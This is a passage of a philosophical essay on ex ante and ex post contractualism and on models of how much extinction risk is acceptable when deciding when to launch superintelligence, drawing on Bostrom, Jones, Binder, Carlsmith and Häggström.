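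The ex post view may also forbid many ordinary activities. Aviation and bridge building kill a few people in any large population, and few of those who benefit would suffer anything as bad as death without them. Aaron James defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) with the example of ambulances. We let them break traffic rules, although this slightly raises everyone's risk of being hit, because each of us may one day need to reach a hospital quickly.

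Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, adds an odder problem, which is that an ex post contractualist's verdict on a risk may depend on whether a state or its counties make the decision. Suppose every Californian will lose a little finger to polluted groundwater unless the authorities add a chemical that gives each person a one-in-40-million risk of death. California has about 40 million people, so if the state decides for all of them, it faces a 63% chance that at least one person will die, and an ex post contractualist may have to forbid the chemical. If each county decides separately, a county of 450,000 people faces only about a 1% chance of a death, and each county may go ahead, even though every Californian faces the same risk in either case.

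The ex ante view also has a well-known problem, which is that it might permit a rule letting doctors pick a few people at random for painful, dangerous experiments, because the rule could improve everyone's prospects by speeding up medical progress. Frick's solution is to require that each separate action under the rule be justifiable to everyone at the time. Suikkanen (2019) calls this the decomposition test in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. The random selection might pass, but experimenting on the people selected would not. A long AI project would have to pass the same test at each stage, even if everyone had good prospects at the start.

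### Deciding with full information

In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force had to decide whether to recommend routine mammograms for all women in their forties. Early diagnosis saves some lives, but screening and follow-up tests also cause physical and psychological harm. The task force judged that the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman, and it recommended against routine screening. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve point out that this recommendation gave each woman slightly better prospects but meant more early deaths.

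Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that ex ante Pareto can be the wrong guide in such cases. In their example, Adam and Bill, both ten, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She can make only one of two medicines and must give it to both boys. The first leaves each boy with a considerable visual impairment, valued at 0.8, where full sight is 1. The second leaves one boy with full sight and the other with a severe impairment, valued at 0.65, and each boy is equally likely to get either result. The second medicine therefore gives each boy an expected value of 0.825, so ex ante Pareto favors it.

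Now suppose Teresa knew that Adam would be the lucky one. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that she ought to care especially about whoever is worst off, so she should choose the first medicine for Bill's sake, even though the second has the higher total (1.65 against 1.6). If she knew that Bill would be lucky, she should choose it for Adam's sake. She therefore already knows what she would choose with full information, and it would be irrational to choose anything else. A guardian who knew no more than Teresa would approve of the second medicine for either boy. But an ideal guardian would know which boy would be lucky, and the unlucky boy's guardian would object to the second medicine.

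The argument depends on the special concern for the worst off. Someone who cared only about total well-being would pick the second medicine with or without the extra information. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also allow that an equal chance may be worth something in itself. If that chance makes the unlucky boy's fate less unfair, Teresa might reasonably choose the second medicine, but she would then count that fairness as part of both possible outcomes.

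They add that if Teresa could easily learn which boy would lose, she ought to find out. She could not justify the second medicine to him by saying she didn't know, because she had chosen not to find out. An AI company that never tried to find out which countries or professions would bear the losses would be in the same position.

### Known and unknown victims

Rüger argues that ex ante contractualism makes ignorance matter far too much. Suppose doctors test all one million children and find 1,000 who cannot benefit from Vaccine 3, but then lose the names in a computer failure. The same children are still doomed, but as far as anyone knows, each child now has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed. Ex ante contractualism therefore permits a vaccine that it would forbid if the names were still known.

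In a second case, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, which would kill the person inside, or at the 25 heavy ones, whose flying debris would disfigure the people in them. Disfigurement lowers the value of a life from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will tell you to save her, because no one else stands to lose nearly as much.

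Then the villain makes the glass opaque, and nobody knows who is in which box. If he shoots at the heavy boxes, each hostage's expected utility is (1 × 10 + 25 × 9.5) / 26, or about 9.52. If he shoots at the ordinary box, it is (25 × 10) / 26, or about 9.62. Ex ante contractualists must now let the person in the ordinary box die, although the person in each box stands to lose the same as before. With 20 hostages instead of 26, the same calculation would favor saving the person in the ordinary box. Rüger thinks this is the kind of adding up across people that contractualism was supposed to avoid.

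A defender can reply that all 26 hostages would ask for the shot at the ordinary box. Frick also challenges the ex post view with the case of Clara, a child who faces the choice of vaccines alone. If she takes Vaccine 2 and dies, she has no complaint, since it was a good bet for her. Suikkanen explains that, in the mass vaccination, ex post contractualists have to say that a child who dies after the same bet has a legitimate complaint because someone else would have died if that child had been lucky. It is hard to see why that should matter to the child.

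### Two middle positions

Steuwer thinks both sides overlook a difference between ignorance and chance. Suppose a government can avert a disaster in two ways. If it chooses the first, a man called Bob Johnson will lose his leg. The second spreads dust over California, where it will kill exactly one of 40 million people, someone with a rare genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who has it, but that person already exists and is certain to die if the dust is spread. Steuwer therefore gives "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" a complaint of full strength, which outweighs Bob's.

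In another version, a truly random roulette wheel selects the Californian who will die. Before it spins, no particular person is certain to die, so each Californian has only a tiny complaint and the government may spare Bob's leg. Steuwer calls the victim of the dust "doomed" and the victim of the wheel "luckless". On this view, Rüger's missing records and opaque glass make no difference, because the victims are doomed whether or not anyone knows their names.

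The distinction also matters for hypothetical consent. If people would agree to the dust only because they do not know about their own genes, their hypothetical consent gives a decision-maker little reason to release it. Consent to the wheel is different because people could know everything about themselves and still have reason to accept the risk. One difficulty is that every victim might seem doomed if the laws of physics settle everything in advance. Steuwer replies that what matters is whether an event is settled at the level at which people make decisions. Nothing we know about drivers and their choices settles who will die in a car crash next year, even if the positions of all the particles do. The view also depends on describing people by their situations instead of by name, which is more complicated when they are not yet born.

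Suikkanen stays closer to the ex post view but adds a second kind of complaint, about having been exposed to a risk. If Jones plays Russian roulette with Smith's head and the gun does not fire, Smith can still object to having been put at risk. So each child who receives Vaccine 1 can complain of a paralyzed leg and of having faced certain paralysis. A child who dies after Vaccine 2 can complain of death and of having faced a 0.1% risk of it. If complaints about risk carry enough weight, Vaccine 2 is the better choice, as most people think it is, even though the child's death still counts in full.

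It is hard to say how much they should weigh. Suikkanen says that some version of the theory will fit whatever we think about such cases, depending on the weight we choose. This flexibility protects the theory from counterexamples but makes it less useful for a new case such as AI, where people already disagree about the verdict.

### Compensation

Many risky activities seem acceptable partly because someone will compensate the victims. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) argues that ex ante contractualism cannot properly explain this. In one example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm when debris falls from an airplane. The ten million people in his position each had a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate a victim. One scheme pays that sum to each person injured, and another pays 50 cents to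 everyone at risk and nothing more to the victims.

Both schemes cost an expected $5 million and are worth 50 cents in advance to each person, so a risk-neutral person has no reason to prefer either. If the second scheme paid a dollar, that person would prefer it. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb after his injury that he is owed nothing more because he received his dollar. An ex ante contractualist might answer that we have a separate duty to help people in trouble. Endörfer replies that if this duty covers only emergency care, Jeb is still treated callously. If it is generous enough to make up for his injury, ex post contractualists could permit air travel too, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage.

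Risk aversion does not fully solve the problem, because a large enough payment in advance would still tempt a cautious person to give up the insurance. Ex post contractualists avoid the problem by looking at how Jeb ends up. They can permit flying if victims receive full compensation for their injuries, which also makes their theory much less restrictive than it first seemed. But compensation does not excuse everything, and Endörfer thinks it would be wrong to fire a revolver at strangers' legs even if you paid them in full afterwards.

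Endörfer treats death as a harm that no payment can make up for. When a practice is almost certain to kill someone, an ex post contractualist will usually permit it only if forbidding it would cause harms of similar weight, for example by slowing ambulances.

If successful AI put some people out of work, the gains could be used to compensate them. After human extinction, no one would be left to give or receive compensation. The victims could be compensated only by a benefit they received before they died, and that benefit would have to be worth the risk to them in advance. Survivors of a lesser catastrophe could still be compensated, but they could not expect much from a ruined economy or from a tyranny that had caused their losses.

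### When everyone lives or dies together

So far, the problems for ex ante reasoning have come from cases in which some people lose while others gain. Steuwer compares three ways of averting the disaster over California. In the first, the random wheel kills one person. In the second, each of the 40 million people has a gun pointed at them, with an independent one-in-40-million chance of firing. In the third, an otherwise harmless gas has a one-in-40-million chance of turning toxic and killing everyone.

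| | Chance that anyone dies | Number of deaths if anyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 100% | one |
| Guns | 63% | usually one or two |
| Gas | 1 in 40 million | 40 million |

Each Californian runs the same risk in all three cases, and the expected number of deaths is always one. But with the gas, either everyone dies or no one does, so even the person who ends up worst off has only a one-in-40-million chance of dying. Ex post contractualists who discount complaints about harms that may never occur therefore permit the gas, as ex ante contractualists do. Steuwer counts this against the ex post view, because it is more lenient toward the gas than the wheel even though the expected number of deaths is the same.

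A gamble between success with AI and human extinction has the same structure as the gas. Suppose the gamble carries a 60% chance that everyone will have a life worth 100 and a 40% chance that everyone will die, which counts as 0, while restraint would give everyone a life worth 50. The gamble has an expected value of 60 for each person, and no minority dies so that the rest can gain. Teresa could not say in advance which option she would choose with full information, because she would want the gamble if it was going to succeed and restraint if it was not. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that their argument "has no bite" when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated.

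When everyone would share the same outcome, the objection about fairness between winners and losers disappears. The ex ante case for a gamble is therefore stronger when the danger is extinction than when it is a smaller disaster, which may seem perverse. But a shared outcome does not improve the odds, and ex ante Pareto still requires that each person's prospects improve. A healthy child and a dying patient could have very different reasons to welcome the gamble, even if the same catastrophe would kill them both.

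The objection applies again to a survivable catastrophe that harms people unequally. A war with AI-designed weapons might destroy some countries and spare others. If we know in advance who will suffer, their prospects may be worse than under restraint, in which case ex ante Pareto does not support the gamble. The case is harder if nobody knows who will suffer.

Suppose we must choose between two AI projects, each with an even chance of success, and that success would give everyone a life worth 80. If the first project fails, everyone gets 21. If the second fails, a random half of the population gets 40 and the other half gets 4, an average of 22. Each person then expects 50.5 from the first project and 51 from the second, so ex ante Pareto favors the second. But someone who cares especially about the worst off may prefer 21 for everyone to a split between 40 and 4. That person would be indifferent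 between the projects if both were going to succeed and would prefer the first if both were going to fail. By Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's reasoning, we should therefore choose the first.

To compare the second project with restraint, we also have to weight the unfairness of the bad outcome by its probability, because someone with full information would choose the project if it was going to succeed. Suppose we count the worse-off half twice. The second project's failure is then worth (40 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 16, and the project as a whole is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 16 = 48. On this weighting, we should prefer restraint if it would give everyone 50, even though every person has better prospects with the project.

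### Tiny complaints about catastrophe

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, the philosopher Emma Curran uses correlated risk to argue that contractualism gives us little reason to protect the far future. She is arguing against longtermism, which she describes as the view that in many contexts we ought to do what most improves the prospects of future people. She sets the non-identity problem aside, assumes that future people can have the same sort of complaints about their well-being as people alive now, and holds the size of the population fixed. Even with these assumptions, she thinks future people's complaints are very weak.

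In one hypothetical case, 100 million people each have a 0.005% risk of developing a fatal disease. We can afford either a cheap pill that removes this risk, saving 5,000 lives on average, or an expensive treatment that is almost certain to save a man called Arthur, but not both. On the ex ante view, we should still save Arthur, because nobody else has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

If the 100 million risks are independent, an ex post contractualist can favor the pill, since thousands of people will almost certainly die without it. But Curran points out that many of the risks that worry longtermists, including rogue AI and asteroid impacts, are not independent, because either everyone dies or no one does. In that case, there is no outcome in which 5,000 people die, and each of the 100 million complaints about death is discounted by 99.995%, so the ex post view favors Arthur too.

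Curran recognizes that this looks like a reason to reject contractualism. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing the ten million people of a nearby city. It seems absurd that a government should pay for one dying man's treatment instead of protecting the city. She suggests that we should judge a whole program of disaster prevention, which over time will almost certainly save someone. She doubts that this would justify efforts to prevent far-future catastrophes, because each changes the odds so little that we would need an impractical number of them to be almost certain of saving anyone. She also acknowledges that a program with a 70% chance of saving lives seems well worth having, even though on a strict ex post view each complaint in its favor is still weaker than that of one person facing certain death.

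Her argument does less to excuse a gamble on AI than it might seem. The complaints in her cases are weak because we can do so little to change the far future, whereas a decision to build advanced AI could greatly change the odds of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity was eight percentage points higher for rapid progress than for slow progress. If faster progress causes that difference, it adds at least 0.8 percentage points to an average person's risk of death, 160 times the risk in Curran's example. AI developers would also create much of the danger themselves, whereas Arthur's rescuers did not cause the disease that threatens everyone else.

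Even so, someone who faces a 0.8% risk of death has a much weaker complaint than a patient who will die without a treatment that only advanced AI could deliver in time. If we may not add people's complaints together, a few such patients could justify the risk to everyone else, no matter how many people bear it. Frick faces a similar result when he compares rescuing one trapped miner with cutting other miners' risk of death from 3% to 1%. With a million other miners, the safety work would save about 20,000 lives, yet ex ante contractualism still favors the rescue. Frick accepts that the theory goes too far in such cases and that the number of lives lost must also count.

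## The gamble for people already alive

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of diseases and aging that medicine cannot yet cure. Because of these deaths, Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, to risky heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease can expect only a few more months without a bypass. The surgery might kill him at once, but it might also give him many healthy years. Bostrom thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play roulette are safe, whereas everyone alive today will die if nothing changes.

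His working paper considers only people who already exist. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work, so his results cannot establish premise 3, which is about future people. But living people include children, who cannot consent and will experience the outcome for longer than anyone else alive.

### A test based on life expectancy

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He estimates that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, since world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence cured aging, everyone's risk of death might stay at about 0.07% a year, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. Someone with a constant yearly risk *m* lives another 1/*m* years on average, or about 1,400 years at this rate.

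Suppose that launching also has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. It then raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1400 > 40.

This holds as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1400, or about 97%.

The general version allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. A person's remaining life is then worth *q*₀/*m*₀ without the launch and *q*₁/*m*₁ after a success. Launching is better if (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ is greater than *q*₀/*m*₀, which means that

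*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

The 97% limit comes mostly from the 1,400-year figure. If success extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. When a reader called the 1,400 years arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had chosen it "somewhat arbitrarily". He wanted to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk from AI is quite high.

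The limit also depends on whether people value later years less. Bostrom considers a discount rate of 3%, at which a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as the coming year. With constant mortality, a life is then worth 1/(*m* + 0.03) instead of 1/*m*. This is about 18 discounted years without superintelligence (1/0.055) and about 33 after a success (1/0.0307), so the limit falls to about 44% (1 − 0.0307/0.055). Longer lives would hardly raise it, because at this rate even an endless life is worth only 33.3 discounted years.

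| Average remaining life after success | Limit on *x*, no discounting | Limit on *x*, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| 1,400 years, each twice as good | 99% | 72% |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |
| 60 years, each twice as good | 67% | 58% |

People may also value extra years less when they already expect to have many. Bostrom represents this by raising the total number of years to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Without discounting, this lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%. But someone with these preferences would accept a 40% risk of immediate death for a chance to double their remaining life, since 0.6 × 2^0.74 is about 1. Bostrom remarks that few people would risk their lives on a coin flip for the same gain. Most would probably refuse at 40% too, so the formula may understate how cautious people are.

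### Waiting for a safer launch

A patient may postpone an operation if surgeons are getting better at it, and humanity could likewise delay superintelligence while researchers make it safer, but people would continue to die in the meantime.

Suppose that safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a tenth each year. If the risk is now 20%, another year of research removes 2 percentage points. But at Bostrom's average mortality, 2.5% of people die during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch. The delay therefore also costs 2 percentage points, and there is little to gain from waiting longer. In Bostrom's model, life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

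(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *r* is the rate of safety progress. When the risk falls by a tenth each year, *r* is 0.105 and this threshold is about 19%.

This table shows how long he finds it best to wait, without discounting:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
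| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The best wait before launching AI is short when safety research is fast, because the danger soon passes, and also when it is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little. Discounting makes some waits much longer. With a 50% initial risk that falls by 1% a year, a 3% discount rate changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

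Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system ready to launch, since they can then study the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly until that point and then pausing, usually for a few months to a few years. He also warns that a badly managed pause could push development into secret military programs or turn into a permanent ban.

A medical breakthrough would strengthen the case for delaying superintelligence. If people could expect age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most people alive today would still be there to benefit. In a discussion with readers, Bostrom remarked that technical progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far. As one reader complained, the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. That omission matters because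 the case for taking a dangerous option depends on how likely a safer one is to arrive in time.

### Old and young

An average of 40 years combines people with very different prospects. An 80-year-old with ten years left may die before a safer launch, while a healthy teenager can wait decades. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people should.

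He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier, because sick and elderly people have less to lose and less time to wait. People in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

The result could be different if we gave priority to people who have lived the fewest years. Bostrom rejects that idea with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and the only dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. Bostrom does not think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just from having lived fewer years so far.

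Perhaps about 70 years make a full life, and living much longer adds little. On that view, an early launch risks depriving young people of a normal lifespan, and success would be worth less, so the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom suspects that this view seems plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study suggests that old people value staying alive, but also that they are reluctant to give up time they already have for a better quality of life, and the gamble partly involves that trade.

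### A child alive today

A child who is already alive most closely matches the surgical case. He will exist whatever anyone decides about AI, so the non-identity problem does not arise. He cannot consent, and he would face both the risk and the benefit himself.

A healthy boy of three can expect to live another 70 years. If success with superintelligence would extend that to 1,400 years, then by Bostrom's test, launching it now would raise his life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction were below 1 − 70/1400, or 95%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 70/90, or about 22%.

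Discounting makes a bigger difference for him than for the average adult. A constant yearly risk of death doesn't fit a child well, because healthy children rarely die. If we assume instead that he will live exactly 70 more years, those years are worth about 29.3 at a 3% discount rate. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 32.6, so the limit is 1 − 29.3/32.6, or about 10%. If success added exactly 20 years to his 70, the limit would be about 6%.

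His parents could therefore accept a risk of 95% or refuse one of 7%, depending on how much AI would extend his life and how much they discount his distant future. The discount rate is especially hard to choose for him. An adult may decide to care less about her own old age, but it is less clear that parents may make that choice for their son.

Even if launching now is better for him than never launching, waiting may be better still. Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year, to 2.4% in 20 years. Suppose also that until then his yearly risk of death is the same as it would be after a success, about one in 1,400. We can compare him with a woman of 80 who has a constant one-in-ten risk of dying each year:

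| | Life expectancy if launch is now | Life expectancy if launch is in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Boy of three | 1,120 years | about 1,366 years |
| Woman of 80 | 1,120 years | about 194 years |

The boy loses almost nothing by the delay, since he will very probably still be alive at 23, while the woman would probably be dead by then. If his parents thought only of him, they would wait, just as they would wait for a better surgeon if his operation were not urgent. Launching now would expose him to a much greater danger, mainly for the sake of people who are older or sicker.

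The girl with the heart defect would have more reason to hurry, since she has only ten years left. If AI could give her another 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 10/60, or about 83%, the same as for her operation. A launch in 20 years would come too late for her. So the surgical comparison works well for children with a fatal illness, but most children don't have one.

AI developers could also ask the parents of living children for permission, but they have not. If the launch were 15 years away, the boy would be 18 and could answer for himself.

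### Longer lives or greater wealth

Bostrom's highest limits depend on AI extending lives. The economist Charles Jones asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how much risk people should accept if AI makes them much richer. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

In one version, people value consumption logarithmically, so each doubling adds the same amount to their well-being. AI in this example has a 1% chance of ending the world each year, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. Society would use the technology for 40 years, according to Markus Academy's (2023) summary of Jones's talk. Over that period, consumption would grow by a factor of 55, and the chance of extinction would be about one in three.

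A short calculation reproduces these results. Suppose that a year of life at today's level of consumption is worth 6 units, and that a 1% rise in consumption adds 0.01. If AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, it adds 0.1 units each year. A 1% yearly risk of extinction creates an expected loss of 1% of the value of a year of life, or 0.06 units at first, so the growth is worth the risk. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more and the expected loss grows. After 40 years, a year of life is worth 10 units and the yearly loss reaches 0.1, which equals the gain, so people would stop using AI. With a 2% yearly risk, the loss would be 0.12 from the beginning, which exceeds the gain, so the same people would never use AI.

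Jones finds that people should be much more cautious if extra consumption loses its value faster. If each doubling of consumption adds only half as much well-being as the one before (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 in his model), then with the same starting figures, no amount of wealth could make a year of life worth more than 7 units. Society would stop using AI after about four and a half years, having accepted a total extinction risk of about 4%. Jones finds that this caution extends even to cases where AI makes growth explode, as long as the well-being that consumption can bring has an upper limit.

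People in Jones's model can tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality, so the case for accepting a high risk depends mainly on medical progress. That case would be much weaker if superintelligence made people rich without extending their lives much. It would also be weaker if specialized AI could provide most of the medicine without the same danger. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model to include economic growth without AI and safety progress during a pause. Both make waiting more attractive, since people would get richer anyway and face less danger later.

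People who are willing to take a risk can still have good reason to pay a lot to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP each year to reduce the risk from AI is worthwhile, even if future generations count for nothing.

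### Killing 97% of people for certain

In a footnote, Bostrom says that *x* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. One reader based an objection on this, imagining that launching superintelligence was certain to kill a random 97% of people and that everyone else would live for 1,400 years. Each person's life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1400 = 42 years, the same as with a 97% chance that everyone dies. Both options pass the test, since 42 is more than 40, but almost everyone would consider the mass killing monstrous. The reader thought the gamble was even worse, because the 240 million survivors of the killing could at least have children and rebuild.

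Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be misleading. His later models include some of what the simple one omits. He added that killing people selected by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. A lottery would also leave a few people with very long lives and everyone else dead, which matters to anyone who values equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

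The point about equality is sound, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that their objection to ex ante reasoning does not apply when everyone shares the same outcome. But extinction, unlike the killing, also ends the human species, and a model that counts only existing people cannot account for that difference. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing progress is less helpful to a company that knowingly launches a system with a high chance of killing everyone, because the company would be imposing the danger itself, even if it hoped that no one would die.

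The simple model also leaves out survivable catastrophe. Another reader worried that people could end up in inescapable servitude to whoever controls the AI. Suppose that failure, instead of killing everyone, gave each person 1,400 years of a life as bad as success would be good. If *y* is the chance of this, the average remaining life is worth (1 − 2*y*) × 1400, and the limit falls from 97% to just under 49%. Children would be especially exposed, since they would probably spend most of their lives in these conditions even if AI did not extend their lifespans.

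### What the patients want

Several readers objected that the paper leaves out what people care about besides living longer. People may want their children to be happy, humanity to survive, or the world to remain one they understand, and some don't want to live for centuries. Similarly, a surgeon may know which operation would add the most years to a patient's life, but the patient may have other priorities.

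Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He replied that patients normally make the final decision about surgery, and that analyzing the tradeoffs can help them make it. He said such analysis can also help with decisions about AI, whoever ought to make them. He also said that he does not endorse the paper's perspective as the whole truth about ethics, but thinks it may be part of a more complicated view.

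The paper does discuss concern for family. Grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may prefer an earlier one for their parents' sake, and Bostrom expects the two effects to roughly cancel. He leaves concern for descendants not yet born, or for humanity as a whole, to a separate analysis of how to minimize the risk of extinction.

Concern for future generations could greatly change the result of Bostrom's model. One reader adapted the model to people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, someone who cares only about existing people does best to wait about eight months before launch, and can expect to live 1,120 years. Someone who accepts 1,008 years instead can wait about 11 years, which reduces the risk at launch from about 19%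 to about 6%. Many parents and grandparents would probably consider that a small sacrifice.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes the paper more harshly. He finds Bostrom's exclusive focus on existing people surprising, because Bostrom's earlier work helped establish the idea that the far future matters enormously. He also accuses Bostrom of giving himself a convenient way to answer any complaint about recklessness, which is to say that he was only working out what one perspective implies. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but he summarizes its possible practical upshot as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which is advice to move quickly toward superintelligence and then slow down.

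Häggström points out that some of Bostrom's calculations favor launching immediately at a 95% risk of catastrophe. This happens in the model without discounting when safety research makes no progress. At a 3% discount rate and with no improvement in the quality of life, the best choice in that case is never to launch. Häggström's main complaint, which does not depend on the exact number, is that ordinary people would probably not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. Someone could reply that they misunderstand their own interests, but he regards overriding them on that basis as unacceptable paternalism.

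He also notes that the paper does not mention consent. He thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Such a majority would give living adults a say, which neither life expectancy nor hypothetical consent can replace. It would not settle what is fair to the three-year-old boy, because his parents would vote alongside many people who cannot wait as long as he can.

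## Why later people lose little by waiting

The three-year-old boy can wait 20 years for a safer launch because he will very probably still be alive when it comes. A woman born in 2100 could wait even more easily. She would benefit as much from a success in 2070 as from one today, because both come before her birth. Delay would harm her only if another disaster struck first that successful AI would have prevented. For now we treat people born later as one continuing group, as if the same people would exist whenever AI arrived. We test that assumption in the next section.

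### Never, now or later

Premise 3 of the argument compares building advanced AI now with restraint, which means never building it. But humanity could also build it later, after more safety research. Suppose that later people's lives would be worth 100 if the AI succeeds, 50 under restraint, and 0 if it fails, because failure means extinction. If building it today has an 80% chance of success, the expected value for them is 80, which is 30 more than under restraint. If waiting a few decades would raise the overall chance of success to 94%, the expected value of waiting is 94, which is 14 more than that of building it today.

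A guardian must also consider safer alternatives, just as the girl's parents must consider a safer surgeon, so the 30 points do not justify launching today.

Comparing a launch now with a launch later matters only if the risk can change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, the choice of launch date can also make the risk larger or smaller.

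### How long to wait

Bostrom credits Binder with a minimal model of this choice, published in 2021. The model weighs the background risk that something other than AI destroys humanity during the wait against the risk that the launch goes wrong, which falls as safety research progresses.

Let *b* be the background risk per year and *s*(*t*) the chance that a launch after *t* years succeeds. Humanity survives the wait with probability e^(−*bt*), so its overall chance of reaching a successful outcome is

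e^(−*bt*) × *s*(*t*).

The best time to launch is when this product is as large as possible. Setting its derivative to zero gives

*s*′(*t*) / *s*(*t*) = *b*.

The left side is the proportional increase in the chance of success from waiting a little longer. Waiting does more good than harm until this increase falls below the background risk.

Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year, and the AI risk is 20% now and falls by about a twentieth each year, so that after *t* years it is 20% × e^(−0.05*t*). Waiting one year raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to about 81%, a proportional gain of 1.2%. That is twelve times the background risk, so waiting is worthwhile. Each further year gains less, because less AI risk remains.

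If the AI risk falls at a steady rate *r*, the condition for launching is met once the risk is down to *b*/(*b* + *r*). Here that is 0.001/0.051, or about 2%, which the risk reaches after about 46 years. The chance of surviving the wait is about 95.5%, and the chance that the launch then succeeds is about 98%, so the overall chance of success is about 94%, compared with 80% for launching at once.

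Later people also lose little by waiting somewhat too long. After 100 years, their overall chance would still be about 90%, and launching today would be better for them only if the delay lasted more than 220 years. But they should not insist on perfect safety, because after the 46th year the other dangers grow faster than the AI risk shrinks. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith makes the same point against advocates of a pause who would lift it only after something like a formal proof of safety.

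In the model, every success is equally good and every failure is extinction. The case for waiting would be stronger if failure were instead a catastrophe that people survived. For example, if failure meant a permanent tyranny as bad as success would be good, the best delay for later people would grow from 46 years to about 60.

### The conflict with people alive now

The same formula works for a living person, except that *b* is now that person's yearly chance of dying from any cause. If *b* is 2.5%, as Bostrom assumes, the best time to launch is as soon as the AI risk is below 0.025/0.075, or about 33%. The risk is already at 20%, so the average living person does best with an immediate launch. Bostrom's own life-expectancy model gives almost the same threshold on this risk curve, about 32%.

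In this example, later people want a wait of 46 years and the average living person wants none, even though everyone assumes the same current risk and the same rate of safety progress. They differ because living people lose most of what they hoped for if they die before the launch, while later people can still get what they hoped for as long as humanity survives.

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%. Bostrom gets his figure by dividing one by the 40 years the average person has left, which treats people as equally likely to die at any age. Few people die young and the risk climbs steeply later, so the lower figure better describes the share of people who would die in each of the next few years of delay. It is too low for longer delays, because the people now alive will grow old.

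The table gives the chance of living to see a success, or for later people the chance that humanity achieves one:

| | Later people (0.1% a year) | Living person at 2.5% a year | Living person at 0.75% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Launch in 10 years | 87% | 68% | 82% |
| Launch in 46 years | 94% | 31% | 69% |

At the lower death rate, the best delay for the average living person is between eight and nine years. Most living people would then agree with later people about the first several years of delay and disagree about the decades after that. The interests of anyone old or seriously ill would still conflict sharply with those of later people.

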